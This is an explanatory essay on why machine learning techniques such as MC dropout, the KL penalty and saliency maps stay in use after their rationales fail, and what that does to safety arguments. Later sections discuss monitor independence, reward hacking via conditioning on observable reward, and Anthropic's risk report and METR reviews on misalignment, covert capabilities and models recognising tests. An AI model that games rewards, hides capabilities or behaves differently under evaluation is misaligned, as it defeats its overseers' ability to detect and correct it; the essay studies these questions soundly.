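The best-supported explanation is convenience, since people who use these techniques mostly say they need few resources and are easy to add to an existing system. Criticism also spreads poorly. In several fields, papers that refute a claim get far fewer citations than the papers that made it, and the few examples from machine learning look similar. Impressive names and demand from reviewers, customers or regulators probably matter too, but there is little evidence of how much. Researchers disagree about whether using a technique without a sound theory is a fault.

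### Performance and cost

Users have little reason to examine the theory behind a technique that scores well, and MC dropout has scored well in some tests. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal noticed that researchers often trained new Bayesian methods until performance stopped improving, but compared them with baselines trained for only a fixed number of steps. Given equal training, MC dropout matched or beat several methods whose inventors had claimed to improve on it. This result helps explain why researchers keep MC dropout as a baseline, but the comparison used standard regression datasets, where the test cases resemble the training cases, so it doesn't show that the method detects unfamiliar inputs.

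For years, hardly anyone measured how well saliency maps worked as explanations, so good scores can't account for their popularity. The 2017 paper that introduced SmoothGrad, as quoted by Chaszczewicz, said there was no ground truth to measure the maps against and judged them by eye.

Techniques outlast their rationales partly because they are easy to implement and need little extra computation. *What my deep model doesn't know* (2015), which promoted MC dropout, shows the method in a few lines of code. Gal and Ghahramani promised uncertainty estimates without extra computational complexity or any loss of accuracy. Papers from 2026 still give similar practical reasons for choosing dropout over an ensemble.

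But people also keep some techniques for reasons other than saving compute. Guided backpropagation takes one backward pass, the same as the plain gradient, so anyone who prefers it must have another reason, most likely its cleaner pictures. A KL penalty takes more compute than no penalty, because the program also has to run the reference model on every output. Developers of reasoning models who keep the penalty do so mainly because they think it stabilises training.

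There seems to be no survey of why developers chose any of these three techniques. The evidence comes from their papers, where citing a small computing budget is easier than admitting they hadn't read the criticism.

### How refuted claims keep their citations

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied in unusual detail a medical claim that kept its authority despite contrary evidence. The claim was that muscle fibres in inclusion body myositis produce β-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

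Ten of the papers contained the main experimental data. Four supported the belief and received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each. The other six weakened or contradicted it and received 6 per cent, or about two each. The laboratory's reputation doesn't explain the gap, because one research group wrote all four supportive papers and two of the critical ones. Later papers left out the critical data, although nobody had published a rebuttal of them.

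Papers with no data of their own did much to spread the belief. Greenberg found that 63 per cent of the citation chains he traced ran through a single review article. The claims also became more certain as they were cited. One paper had said that certain deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the statement that the deposits come first. Something similar seems to have happened to MC dropout. Gal and Ghahramani discussed the infinite divergence in an appendix, but some later users write as if the link with Bayesian inference were settled.

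Greenberg studied one belief in one specialty, but smaller studies elsewhere found a similar imbalance. Jeannette Banobi and colleagues followed seven fisheries papers, all of which, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011), had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. F1000's *Rebut this* reports that other papers cited the seven originals 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals 323 times, and that an original averaged 17 times as many citations a year as a rebuttal.

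Psychology papers lose some citations when other researchers fail to reproduce their results, but on average they keep most of them. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared the citations of 228 such papers after the failure with the trend before it. They estimated that the failure reduced citations from about 24 to 21 a year, or 14 per cent, and that the gap widened with time. Other criticism may have contributed to the decline, since the failures were not randomly assigned.

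Citation counts don't show whether the citing papers accepted a critique. In *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, Letrud and Hernes (2019) read 613 articles that cited one of three papers exposing a scientific myth. Of these, 468 affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it.

Counting citations can also make a refuted claim look more popular than it is. Branch (2013), in *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, looked at 664 papers citing a 2006 study known for its disputed projection that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048. Only 11 per cent mentioned the projection. Many papers that cite Gal and Ghahramani may likewise credit them with the procedure without taking a position on the derivation.

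Criticism seems to be more effective when the original authors accept it. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* reports experiments in which belief in a finding fell sharply when its own authors acknowledged that new data had invalidated it. Ghahramani did something close to this in 2018, when he co-wrote Hron and colleagues' critique of the dropout derivation. But the critique also offered a repair, so readers could easily conclude that the problem had been solved.

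### Corrections in machine learning

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that peer-reviewed evidence about published critiques in machine learning is scarce, and they rely partly on anecdotes. They point out that the field's big conferences, unlike journals, generally cannot attach a correction to a paper or force its withdrawal. In one of their examples, a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) had 2 per cent as many citations as the original. In another, the paper that introduced a method called Doc2Vec had nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors had said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. These examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

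One of their cases concerns the KL divergence. An influential OpenAI paper from 2020 gave an exact formula for how far best-of-n sampling (keeping the highest-scoring of n outputs) moves a model from its starting point:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula is an upper bound. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability and one has a higher score. Best-of-2 then returns the higher-scoring answer three times in four. The true divergence is therefore 0.13, while the formula gives 0.19. With n = 100, the true value is 0.69 and the formula gives 3.62.

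Schaeffer and colleagues list Gao and colleagues' work on overoptimisation among the studies that build on this formula. The error may have made little difference to that work, because the bound is nearly exact when the model has so many possible outputs that samples almost never repeat or tie, as is usual with long texts. But Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked.

In March 2026 the website Paper Digest ranked Gal and Ghahramani's paper on MC dropout as the most influential from its 2016 conference. No one seems to have published a count of how many papers citing it also cite the critique, or a summary of what they say about the critique.

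Some techniques, such as Adam, have stayed in use despite famous critiques, so neglect of criticism can't be the whole explanation. Many papers have criticized saliency maps, yet Chaszczewicz notes that researchers still consider such explanations for high-risk decisions in health care.

### Speculation in the form of explanation

Some rationales may have looked sound but been weak from the start. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt complained that machine learning papers often fail to separate explanation, which needs evidence or a precise argument, from speculation, which passes on an untested intuition. They considered speculation useful as long as readers can recognize it.

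"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" uses batch normalization as its main example of speculation presented as explanation. The 2015 batch normalization paper attributed the technique's success to reduced internal covariate shift without saying how to measure the shift. Another paper from the same year already treated it as well known that this shift makes deep networks hard to optimise. By contrast, "Troubling Trends" praises the 2014 paper that introduced dropout, which kept its lengthy comparison of dropout with sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation". Dropout's first rationale was therefore openly speculative, and the Bayesian one came later.

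Lipton and Steinhardt also describe "mathiness", the use of mathematics to impress more than to clarify. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations because equations tend to convince reviewers. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that Adam's convergence theorem was perhaps unnecessary, since it covered convex problems and the paper was about training neural networks, a non-convex problem.

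Some techniques may survive the loss of their rationale because the rationale was never why people used them. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or to get a system working. The Bayesian account of MC dropout only partly passes this test. Developers rely on it when they read the spread of predictions as a measure of what the network hasn't learned, but they mostly choose the dropout rate and other settings by trial and error.

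Names can also help a technique outlast its rationale. Lipton and Steinhardt warn against technical terms whose everyday meaning suggests more than anyone has shown, and against words such as "interpretability" that cover several different ideas. "Attention" and "explanation" seem open to the same objection. The effect of names is plausible, but Lipton and Steinhardt's evidence consists of examples, and deep ensembles succeeded without a Bayesian label, so that label isn't essential. A better test would be to show people the same saliency map under the labels "explanation" and "gradient" and compare how much they trust it.

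### The demand for explanations

People may also keep a technique because someone wants the kind of output it produces. Chaszczewicz cites a 2019 survey in which clinicians described explainability as a way to justify their clinical decisions. A saliency map gives such a clinician something to show a patient or colleague, whether or not it is faithful to the model. The survey is evidence of this demand, but it doesn't show that the demand keeps discredited methods in use. No one seems to have measured how much regulators or customers contribute, either.

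Chaszczewicz's own account is about research, and divides the history of explanation methods into three stages:

1. Researchers introduce a method and show it working in a simple setting, with no guarantee that matters for real tasks.
2. After variations have appeared, someone finds a more demanding way to evaluate them, and the results cast doubt on the method.
3. Further tests and theories disagree with one another, so nobody can say which version suits a given task or when it is reliable.

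Saliency maps and attention weights both fit this pattern. Chaszczewicz's third case, explanations for networks that work on graphs, is more surprising because it had a better start. A molecule, for example, can be represented as a graph with atoms as points and bonds as links. The first specialised method, GNNExplainer, was introduced with a test of whether it could find known patterns planted in artificial graphs. Chaszczewicz reports that the field still ran into the same difficulties.

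The third stage, when the tests themselves are in dispute, helps explain why methods persist. A user can find a respectable paper on either side, and someone who accepts the criticism still has no clearly better method to adopt. But the account comes from three histories that Chaszczewicz chose to illustrate it, so it can't show how many methods are exceptions.

### The alchemy dispute

In a 2017 award speech at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he complained that researchers use techniques they don't understand, and that many algorithms contain added features that are useless or even make the algorithms worse.

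Rahimi accepted that such work can succeed. "There's a place for alchemy. Alchemy worked," he wrote, listing metallurgy, dyes, glass-making and medicines among its results. But alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold and cure diseases with leeches. Rahimi thought this way of working was fine for photo-sharing services, but not for systems that govern health care and public debate.

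Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that the charge was insulting and wrong. His main argument, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, was that practice has often come before theory. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics and the aeroplane preceded aerodynamics, because theorists rarely take up a complicated phenomenon until it has practical importance. In his own field, he said, researchers neglected neural networks for more than ten years despite good results, partly because nobody could prove that training them would converge. He compared using only methods that have a theory to looking for lost keys under the street light when they fell somewhere else.

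The statistician Leo Breiman had reached a similar view earlier, writing in 1995, after refereeing papers for the same conference, that mathematical theory was not critical to the development of machine learning. Breiman (2001) went further and blamed statisticians' attachment to formal models of how data arise for irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions. He argued that it had also kept them from using more suitable methods, such as neural networks, which are judged by how well they predict.

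Lipton and Steinhardt wanted higher standards, but they conceded that it might not have been worthwhile to delay a breakthrough paper in image recognition to test each of its techniques separately. Some of those techniques later proved unnecessary, but the experiments were very expensive and the results very important.

The two sides agreed on more than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical work matters and said the problem was a lack of teaching rather than a lack of theory. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from. In 2018 he and several colleagues proposed running basic sanity tests on results and removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which matter.

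LeCun's history is a good argument against demanding a theory before using a technique, but it is a weaker defence of techniques whose theory has failed, and it doesn't justify citing that theory afterwards. Builders of early steam engines could also see that their engines worked, so they could manage without thermodynamics. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) draws a different comparison, to cryptography before the work of Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. That comparison suits uncertainty estimates and explanations better, because a weak cipher can look just like a strong one until somebody breaks it.

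### Proposals and new pressures

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a separate track for refutations and critiques, where researchers could take part in reviewing critiques of their own papers. This would give people a reason to write critiques. Schaeffer and colleagues describe someone who found that a new training method had outperformed only a badly tuned alternative, but never wrote it up because the field wouldn't value the paper. But a new track wouldn't make people read critiques or cite them accurately, and Letrud and Hernes's results suggest that these failures are a large part of the problem.

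AI writing tools may make techniques more likely to outlast their rationales, because they criticise cited work less often than human authors do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six language models to write replacements. Another AI system then labelled each sentence as supporting, contrasting with or merely mentioning the cited work. Human authors wrote contrasting sentences 19 per cent of the time, and the models 11 to 17 per cent. When the human sentence was critical, the models' replacement was also critical in only 35 to 51 per cent of cases. The models also chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose.

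The test was difficult because the models were given little more than the paper's title and the sentences on either side of the gap, so they couldn't take its findings into account. Newer models may also do better. But a tool that favors famous papers over ones that disagree would tend to cite Gal and Ghahramani for MC dropout and leave out the critique.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a further risk, which it calls replication laundering, in which one AI system generates a claim, a second cites it as earlier evidence, and the claim then reappears as a confirmation. This would resemble how Greenberg's review articles multiplied support for a belief without adding data. Readers could detect it by tracing each citation back to an experiment, but only if someone had recorded which claims came from AI systems.

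## What happens to a safety argument when a rationale it cites fails?

The argument loses whatever support the rationale gave it, which may be most of its support or none. The loss is serious when developers use the rationale to extend test results to untested conditions, to show that errors will be on the safe side, or to show that two safeguards won't fail together. It is minor when tests already support the claim. A 2026 paper on ransomware detection uses MC dropout in all of these ways, and its own measurements are evidence against some of these uses. Outside reviewers of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which relies on other kinds of evidence, accepted its main conclusion but doubted much of the support for it.

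### Four uses of a rationale

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example tested its network only on scans from its existing machines and now wants to use it with a new kind of scanner. A developer can argue that MC dropout measures what the network hasn't learned, so its predictions will spread out on unfamiliar scans and those scans will go to a doctor. This rationale extends the test results to conditions that nobody tested. If it fails, the results are still correct for the old machines, but the hospital has lost its reason to expect similar results from the new one.

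A rationale can also show whether a method will overestimate or underestimate. Overestimating the load on a bridge only wastes steel, so a proof that a method never underestimates the load makes its inaccuracy harmless. The formula for the divergence in best-of-n sampling turned out to be an upper bound, so it can still support an argument that only needs the divergence to be below some limit, but not one that needs the exact value. MC dropout has no such bound, and its spread was too wide in some of the earlier examples and too narrow in others.

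When developers combine safeguards, the benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If each of two monitors misses 10 per cent of harmful outputs and their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent of harmful outputs get past both. If both monitors miss the same outputs, 10 per cent get past. Developers can't distinguish these cases by testing each monitor separately, so they often argue for independence based on how the monitors work.

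The KL penalty is supposed to be a second safeguard that still protects when the reward is wrong. That argument does not hold in Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed example, because the reward and the penalty fail on the same rare outputs.

Sometimes a claim doesn't depend on the rationale cited with it. The hospital's report might describe the network as approximating Bayesian inference, then show that doctors saw 80 per cent of its errors on recent scans from the same machines. The claim about those machines would be just as well supported without the Bayesian description. But if the hospital bought a new scanner and cited the old report, its argument would depend on that description. Similarly, the Bayesian description adds nothing to the measured coverage of Chavare's predictions on the five test crashes, but an engineer who wanted to use the network for a different beam would need either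 that description or new tests.

### When referral stops working

Suppose the network reads 10,000 scans and gets 500 of them (5 per cent) wrong. The hospital sends the 2,000 scans with the most uncertain readings to a doctor, who corrects every error among them. How many errors remain depends on how many of the 500 were in those 2,000 scans.

| | 80% of errors are among the referred scans | Uncertainty is unrelated to error | 10% of errors are among the referred scans |
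|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the doctor corrects | 400 | 100 | 50 |
| Errors that get through | 100 | 400 | 450 |
| Errors that get through, as a share of all scans | 1% | 4% | 4.5% |
| Error rate on scans the doctor doesn't see | 1.25% | 5% | 5.6% |
| Share of referred scans with an error | 20% | 5% | 2.5% |

When uncertainty is unrelated to error, the hospital could choose the 2,000 scans at random and do just as well. Errors still fall from 5 to 4 per cent, but only because a doctor reads a fifth of the scans. In the last column, the network tends to be confident when it is wrong, as the cough detector seemed to be, so referring its most uncertain scans prevents fewer errors than referring scans at random.

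If e is the error rate and c is the share of errors that the doctor sees, the share of all scans with an uncorrected error is e(1 − c). A new scanner can change both numbers. Suppose it doubles the error rate to 10 per cent, and uncertainty no longer predicts error, so c falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The hospital might update the error rate in its safety argument but keep the old value of c. It would then predict uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of scans, when the true figure would be 8 per cent.

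Doctors might notice that they were finding errors in only 10 per cent of referred scans, down from 20 per cent. However, the same drop would occur if the network had improved and was making errors on only 2.5 per cent of scans. To tell the difference, someone has to check some of the scans the network didn't refer.

### A "conservative safety guarantee"

Kabuye, Issac and Neera (2026), in *Agentic SABRE*, use MC dropout to control a system that looks for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. One neural network examines a program's file without running it, and another watches how the program uses the computer's disk and memory. Each makes 30 predictions with dropout on. A third network combines the results into a risk score between 0 and 1. The system takes the larger of the first two networks' standard deviations as its uncertainty and applies these rules:

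1. If the risk is at least 0.99 and the uncertainty is at most 0.229, block the program automatically.
2. Otherwise, if the risk is at least 0.999999 or the uncertainty is above 0.458, send the program to a human analyst.
3. Otherwise, let the program run.

#### The direction of errors

According to Kabuye and colleagues, using the larger standard deviation instead of the average provides "a conservative safety guarantee", which implies that the estimate won't be too low. The larger of two estimates is never below their average, but it is still too low if both estimates are. The researchers acknowledge in two places that MC dropout may underestimate epistemic uncertainty when behaviour keeps changing. They also describe ransomware as changing rapidly to avoid detection, so the guarantee is weakest against these changes, which is when users most need it.

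With the published thresholds, higher uncertainty doesn't always make the system more cautious. It blocks a program with a risk score of 0.995 if the uncertainty is 0.1, but lets it run if the uncertainty is 0.3, because the program then meets neither the condition for blocking nor the conditions for referral. The paper requires the risk threshold for referral to be no higher than the one for blocking, but the published referral threshold is higher. This may be a reporting error, since swapping the two values would send the program to an analyst.

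The uncertainty threshold for referral is also so high, at a standard deviation of 0.458, that few programs would reach it. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, and the average for the behaviour network in one test was 0.072.

The same test measured what happens when ransomware disguises its behaviour. In one disguise it encrypts files slowly, and in the other it masks its use of memory. These are the results for the strongest version of each:

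| | Ransomware detected | Sent to an analyst | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 87.9% | 8.8% | 0.072 |
| Slow encryption | 81.7% | 10.2% | 0.074 |
| Masked memory use | 84.7% | 8.9% | 0.068 |

Under slow encryption, detection fell by 6.2 percentage points and referrals rose by only 1.4. Even if every extra referral was a program that the network would otherwise have missed, most of the newly missed programs still got through. Kabuye and colleagues nonetheless cite the extra referrals as confirmation that the uncertainty estimate works. The estimate failed more clearly when memory use was masked, because the network missed more ransomware while becoming slightly more certain. This result is evidence against their argument that an attacker who lowers the risk score necessarily raises the uncertainty.

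#### New kinds of ransomware

Kabuye and colleagues also use dropout to extend their results to ransomware the system hasn't seen. Accuracy was 88.7 per cent when the test included ransomware families from the training data, and 66.0 per cent with new families. They write that uncertainty rises for new families, so these cases are referred to analysts, but they give no uncertainty or referral figures for this test. Neither of their datasets includes families that appeared after 2021, so anyone who used the system now would depend heavily on this claim.

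They used saliency for a similar purpose. For the network that examines files, they computed the gradient of its output with respect to each input. They also shuffled the values of a feature to see how much performance fell, and looked for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. They concluded that both networks rely on features relevant to ransomware "rather than spurious correlations". If so, that would be a reason to expect good results on new ransomware families.

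The gradient can't support that conclusion. It shows which small changes to the input would alter the output, but a network that relied on a spurious cue would also have large gradients for that cue. Shuffling a feature is a better test of whether the network uses it, and this test doesn't depend on the rationale for saliency maps. But it can't show that the feature will still be informative in future ransomware. The paper says the file network's perfect score may come from quirks of particular families, since the same families appear in its training and test data.

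#### Two networks

The system would be harder to fool if its two networks made unrelated mistakes. Kabuye and colleagues assume that the networks provide independent evidence, but acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. They couldn't check directly because they trained the file network on a collection of 138,047 files and the behaviour network on 11,820 recorded runs, with no ransomware sample in both collections. Testing whether the same programs fool both networks would require files and recordings of the same programs.

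They offer a mathematical argument instead, but it relies on an equation that holds by definition. They observe that the squared size of the change needed to fool the whole system is approximately the sum of the squared sizes of its two parts, one for each network. They take this as a sign that the two changes are unrelated, and infer that an attacker would have a harder task. However, the squared length of two lists of numbers joined end to end always equals the sum of their squared lengths, so the equation would hold even if a single trick fooled both networks.

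#### What the tests support

Some of the paper's claims don't depend on its Bayesian rationale. When the researchers removed the uncertainty estimates from the system's inputs, it missed 58,441 ransomware samples in the behaviour data, up from 43,656. The estimates therefore carried useful information about that dataset, whether or not they measured epistemic uncertainty.

Analysts may also provide more of the safety than the uncertainty estimates do. On the behaviour data, the system sent them 696,675 of about 752,000 samples, or 93 per cent. If analysts could examine that many samples, a random selection of the same size would catch about 93 per cent of the errors.

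### A medical example

The clinical trial researchers relied on feature scores more directly when they took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule didn't affect survival. Dropping such a rule would admit patients whom the trial used to exclude, so the inference affects safety. The scores were themselves the evidence that the rule didn't matter, rather than an extension of an earlier test. Bilodeau's theorem shows that a score near zero is compatible with a large effect. The conclusion therefore has no support unless there is separate evidence, such as a comparison of survival with and without the rule.

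### Language models as predictors

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) use the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty more cautiously. They propose using a powerful language model only to predict what text would appear under given conditions. For example, a user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask the model to predict the researcher's findings a year later. This is safe only if the model predicts what trustworthy people would write. If it assigns a high probability to the text having come from a malicious AI, an accurate prediction could be dangerous.

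The proposal depends on how the model behaves in situations unlike its training data. Hubinger and colleagues write that if people know only that the model learned to predict, "there is nothing we can safely do with it". People need a theory of what the model is doing to extend what they know about it to new situations.

RLHF makes this harder because it might turn a predictor into something else. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that the trained model still behaves like the original predictor with an extra condition, such as that people would approve of the answer. Hubinger and colleagues base part of this hypothesis on the Bayesian reading, citing the idea that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is one way to condition a model. They say they are uncertain whether prediction is the best way to understand models trained with RLHF.

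The part of the Bayesian reading that is still correct isn't enough to support the hypothesis on its own. The formula for the optimum gives the probability of each output for the training prompts, but it doesn't describe how the network produces those outputs. One network might predict what an approved answer would look like, and another might pursue reward. If both gave the same answers to the training prompts, the formula would fit them equally well, but they might behave very differently on other prompts.

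The safety argument would have another gap even if RLHF were exactly Bayesian. Hubinger and colleagues explain that users can condition a predictor only on things someone could observe. In their example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. Conditioning on the camera showing a diamond doesn't guarantee that the diamond is there, because a thief might have taken it and put a screen in front of the camera. Conditioning on a high reward has the same weakness, because it selects answers that the reward model scores well, which may not be good answers.

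Hubinger and colleagues stated their doubts about their RLHF hypothesis, so problems with the Bayesian reading make the hypothesis less likely but don't overturn a firm conclusion. Much of their proposal also doesn't depend on the KL penalty. A prompt conditions the model without it, so the analysis of how to write safe prompts would still hold if the hypothesis were false.

### Anthropic's risk report

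Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk that its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. The supporting evidence includes experience with earlier models and with training designed to produce misalignment, an assessment of the models' behaviour, and monitoring of their use inside the company.

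None of the eight claims mentions MC dropout, the KL penalty or saliency maps, so the failure of the rationales for those techniques would not remove a claim from the argument. It could still affect a detail of the training or testing behind one.

Readers can find it hard to tell how much a piece of evidence contributes to a safety argument. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about safety that others can clearly verify or falsify. Anthropic's argument has a clear structure, but many of its claims use terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". If a reviewer rejects one piece of evidence, readers can't easily work out how much to raise their estimate of the overall risk.

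#### A conclusion that outlived part of its support

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low in February to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training.

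METR's reviewers called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz covered the review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

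Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

This case shows how a conclusion can survive when reviewers reject part of the argument for it. Nobody refuted a theorem or proved that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training don't work. But it still matters which part of the argument the reviewers accept. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, a more capable successor may not be safe. Good alignment training or monitoring might have given some reason to trust the successor too, though that would also need checking. The rating for the models of July 2026 can therefore stay the same while the case for expecting a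 low rating next year gets weaker. Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow as a limitation of its argument.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reached a similarly mixed verdict in November, this time with extensive access to private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This disagreement matters even if the current risk is low, because a warning threshold is useful only if people recognise that a model has crossed it before the danger arrives.

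### Defeaters

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety argument, which may be the claim, the evidence or the step between them. If an audit finds that the hospital's network has missed dozens of tumours, the claim that the system is safe is probably false. If someone mislabelled the scans in the original test, the evidence is unreliable. When a rationale fails, the evidence is unaffected, but the argument loses its reason for inferring the claim from it.

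A safety argument can also cite a safeguard that wasn't running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. An argument that relied on the filters for those chats would have had a false premise, even if the theory behind the filters was sound.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for defeaters deliberately and keeping them in the safety case with the responses to them. Later reviewers can then see which doubts the developers considered and judge the answers for themselves. The hospital might record that "the spread of predictions may not widen on scans from the new machine". It could respond in several ways:

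- It could test the network on scans from the new machine and cite the results in place of the rationale.
- It could limit its claim to the old machines.
- It could send every scan from the new machine to a doctor.
- It could leave the doubt unresolved, estimate how much harm might follow, and ask whoever approves the system to decide whether that is acceptable.

Each objection needs its own answer. Hron and colleagues' repair addresses the objection that the divergence behind MC dropout is infinite, but not Osband's objection that the spread needn't shrink as data accumulate, or the tests in which the spread stayed flat where there were no data. A developer who marked all three as resolved because "the theory has been repaired" would leave the hospital with the same problem. Critics' results can have defeaters too. Yona and Greenfeld's experiments give reason to doubt that guided backpropagation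 always ignores what a network has learned, but they don't show that its maps are reliable.

Anthropic's list of limitations works partly like a record of unresolved defeaters. The company acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some forms of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Listing these doubts helps reviewers, but each one still weakens the safety argument until someone answers it.

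#### When a cited paper is refuted

Developers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date while the system is in use. Under UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles, they should attach measurements to the claims in the case and look at a claim again when a reading is unexpected. This works well for noticing that a vehicle brakes late in the rain, but poorly for noticing that someone has refuted a theorem the safety case cites, because the refutation doesn't change the vehicle or its measurements.

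How the developer cited a paper therefore largely determines whether the safety case is updated when the paper is refuted. If the hospital's safety case lists "the spread of predictions widens on unfamiliar scans" among the conditions for its argument, a study showing that the spread doesn't widen clearly calls for a revision. If the hospital only cites Gal and Ghahramani to support "uncertainty estimation", a reader might not realise that the argument depends on the paper.

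The hospital might not hear about the refutation either, since critiques spread so poorly. Software companies can partly solve a similar problem by checking their programs against public lists of newly discovered security flaws. Developers could keep a list of the results their safety arguments depend on and search for critiques of them before each new version.

Outside review can also force a revision. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report from February did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, posed little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It also released the original review, along with an appendix on the differences between the two, and promised to update its review again if Anthropic's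 final changes materially affected its opinion.

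## Can test results take the place of a failed rationale?

Test results can replace a rationale when a claim covers only inputs like those tested and the failure rate it allows is high enough to measure with a feasible number of tests. Conformal prediction can give an uncertainty score a mathematical guarantee without Bayesian theory. But many safety claims concern inputs that are rare, new or designed to cause failures, and developers need some other reason to expect past results to hold for those.

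### Medicines without a mechanism

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Theories about how treatments work have a worse record than tests of whether they work. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers had reason to think they would work.

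The hospital can judge MC dropout the same way, by counting how many of the network's errors on past scans the method would have sent to a doctor. If the hospital rejected MC dropout on theoretical grounds and chose a method that caught fewer errors, patients would be worse off.

A good test result can depend on conditions that the system will change once it is used. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The hospital records did show this pattern, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital used the predictions to decide who could go home, asthmatic patients would lose the care that had kept them alive. More testing on the same records would only have confirmed that the network was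 accurate.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a monitor passes n tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the "rule of three" comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and advised using it when n is above 30.

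| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16 per cent. The bound can also be wrong. If the true rate were slightly above 0.1 per cent, a developer would still see no failures in 3,000 tests almost one time in 20.

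The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If a developer rewords each of 100 questions 30 times, and all the versions of a question pass or fail together, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests and the bound is 3 per cent. The calculation also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound for 3,000 tests doubles to 0.2 per cent.

Finally, the test inputs have to resemble those the system will receive. Suppose the hospital's 3,000 clean tests all used scans from its old machines, and 5 per cent of future scans will come from a new one. The tests put no limit on failures with the new machine, so the overall failure rate could be just over 5 per cent. Attackers are a harder problem because they choose their inputs. A failure that affects one random input in a billion will almost certainly not appear in 3,000 tests, but an attacker who finds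 such an input can use it every time.

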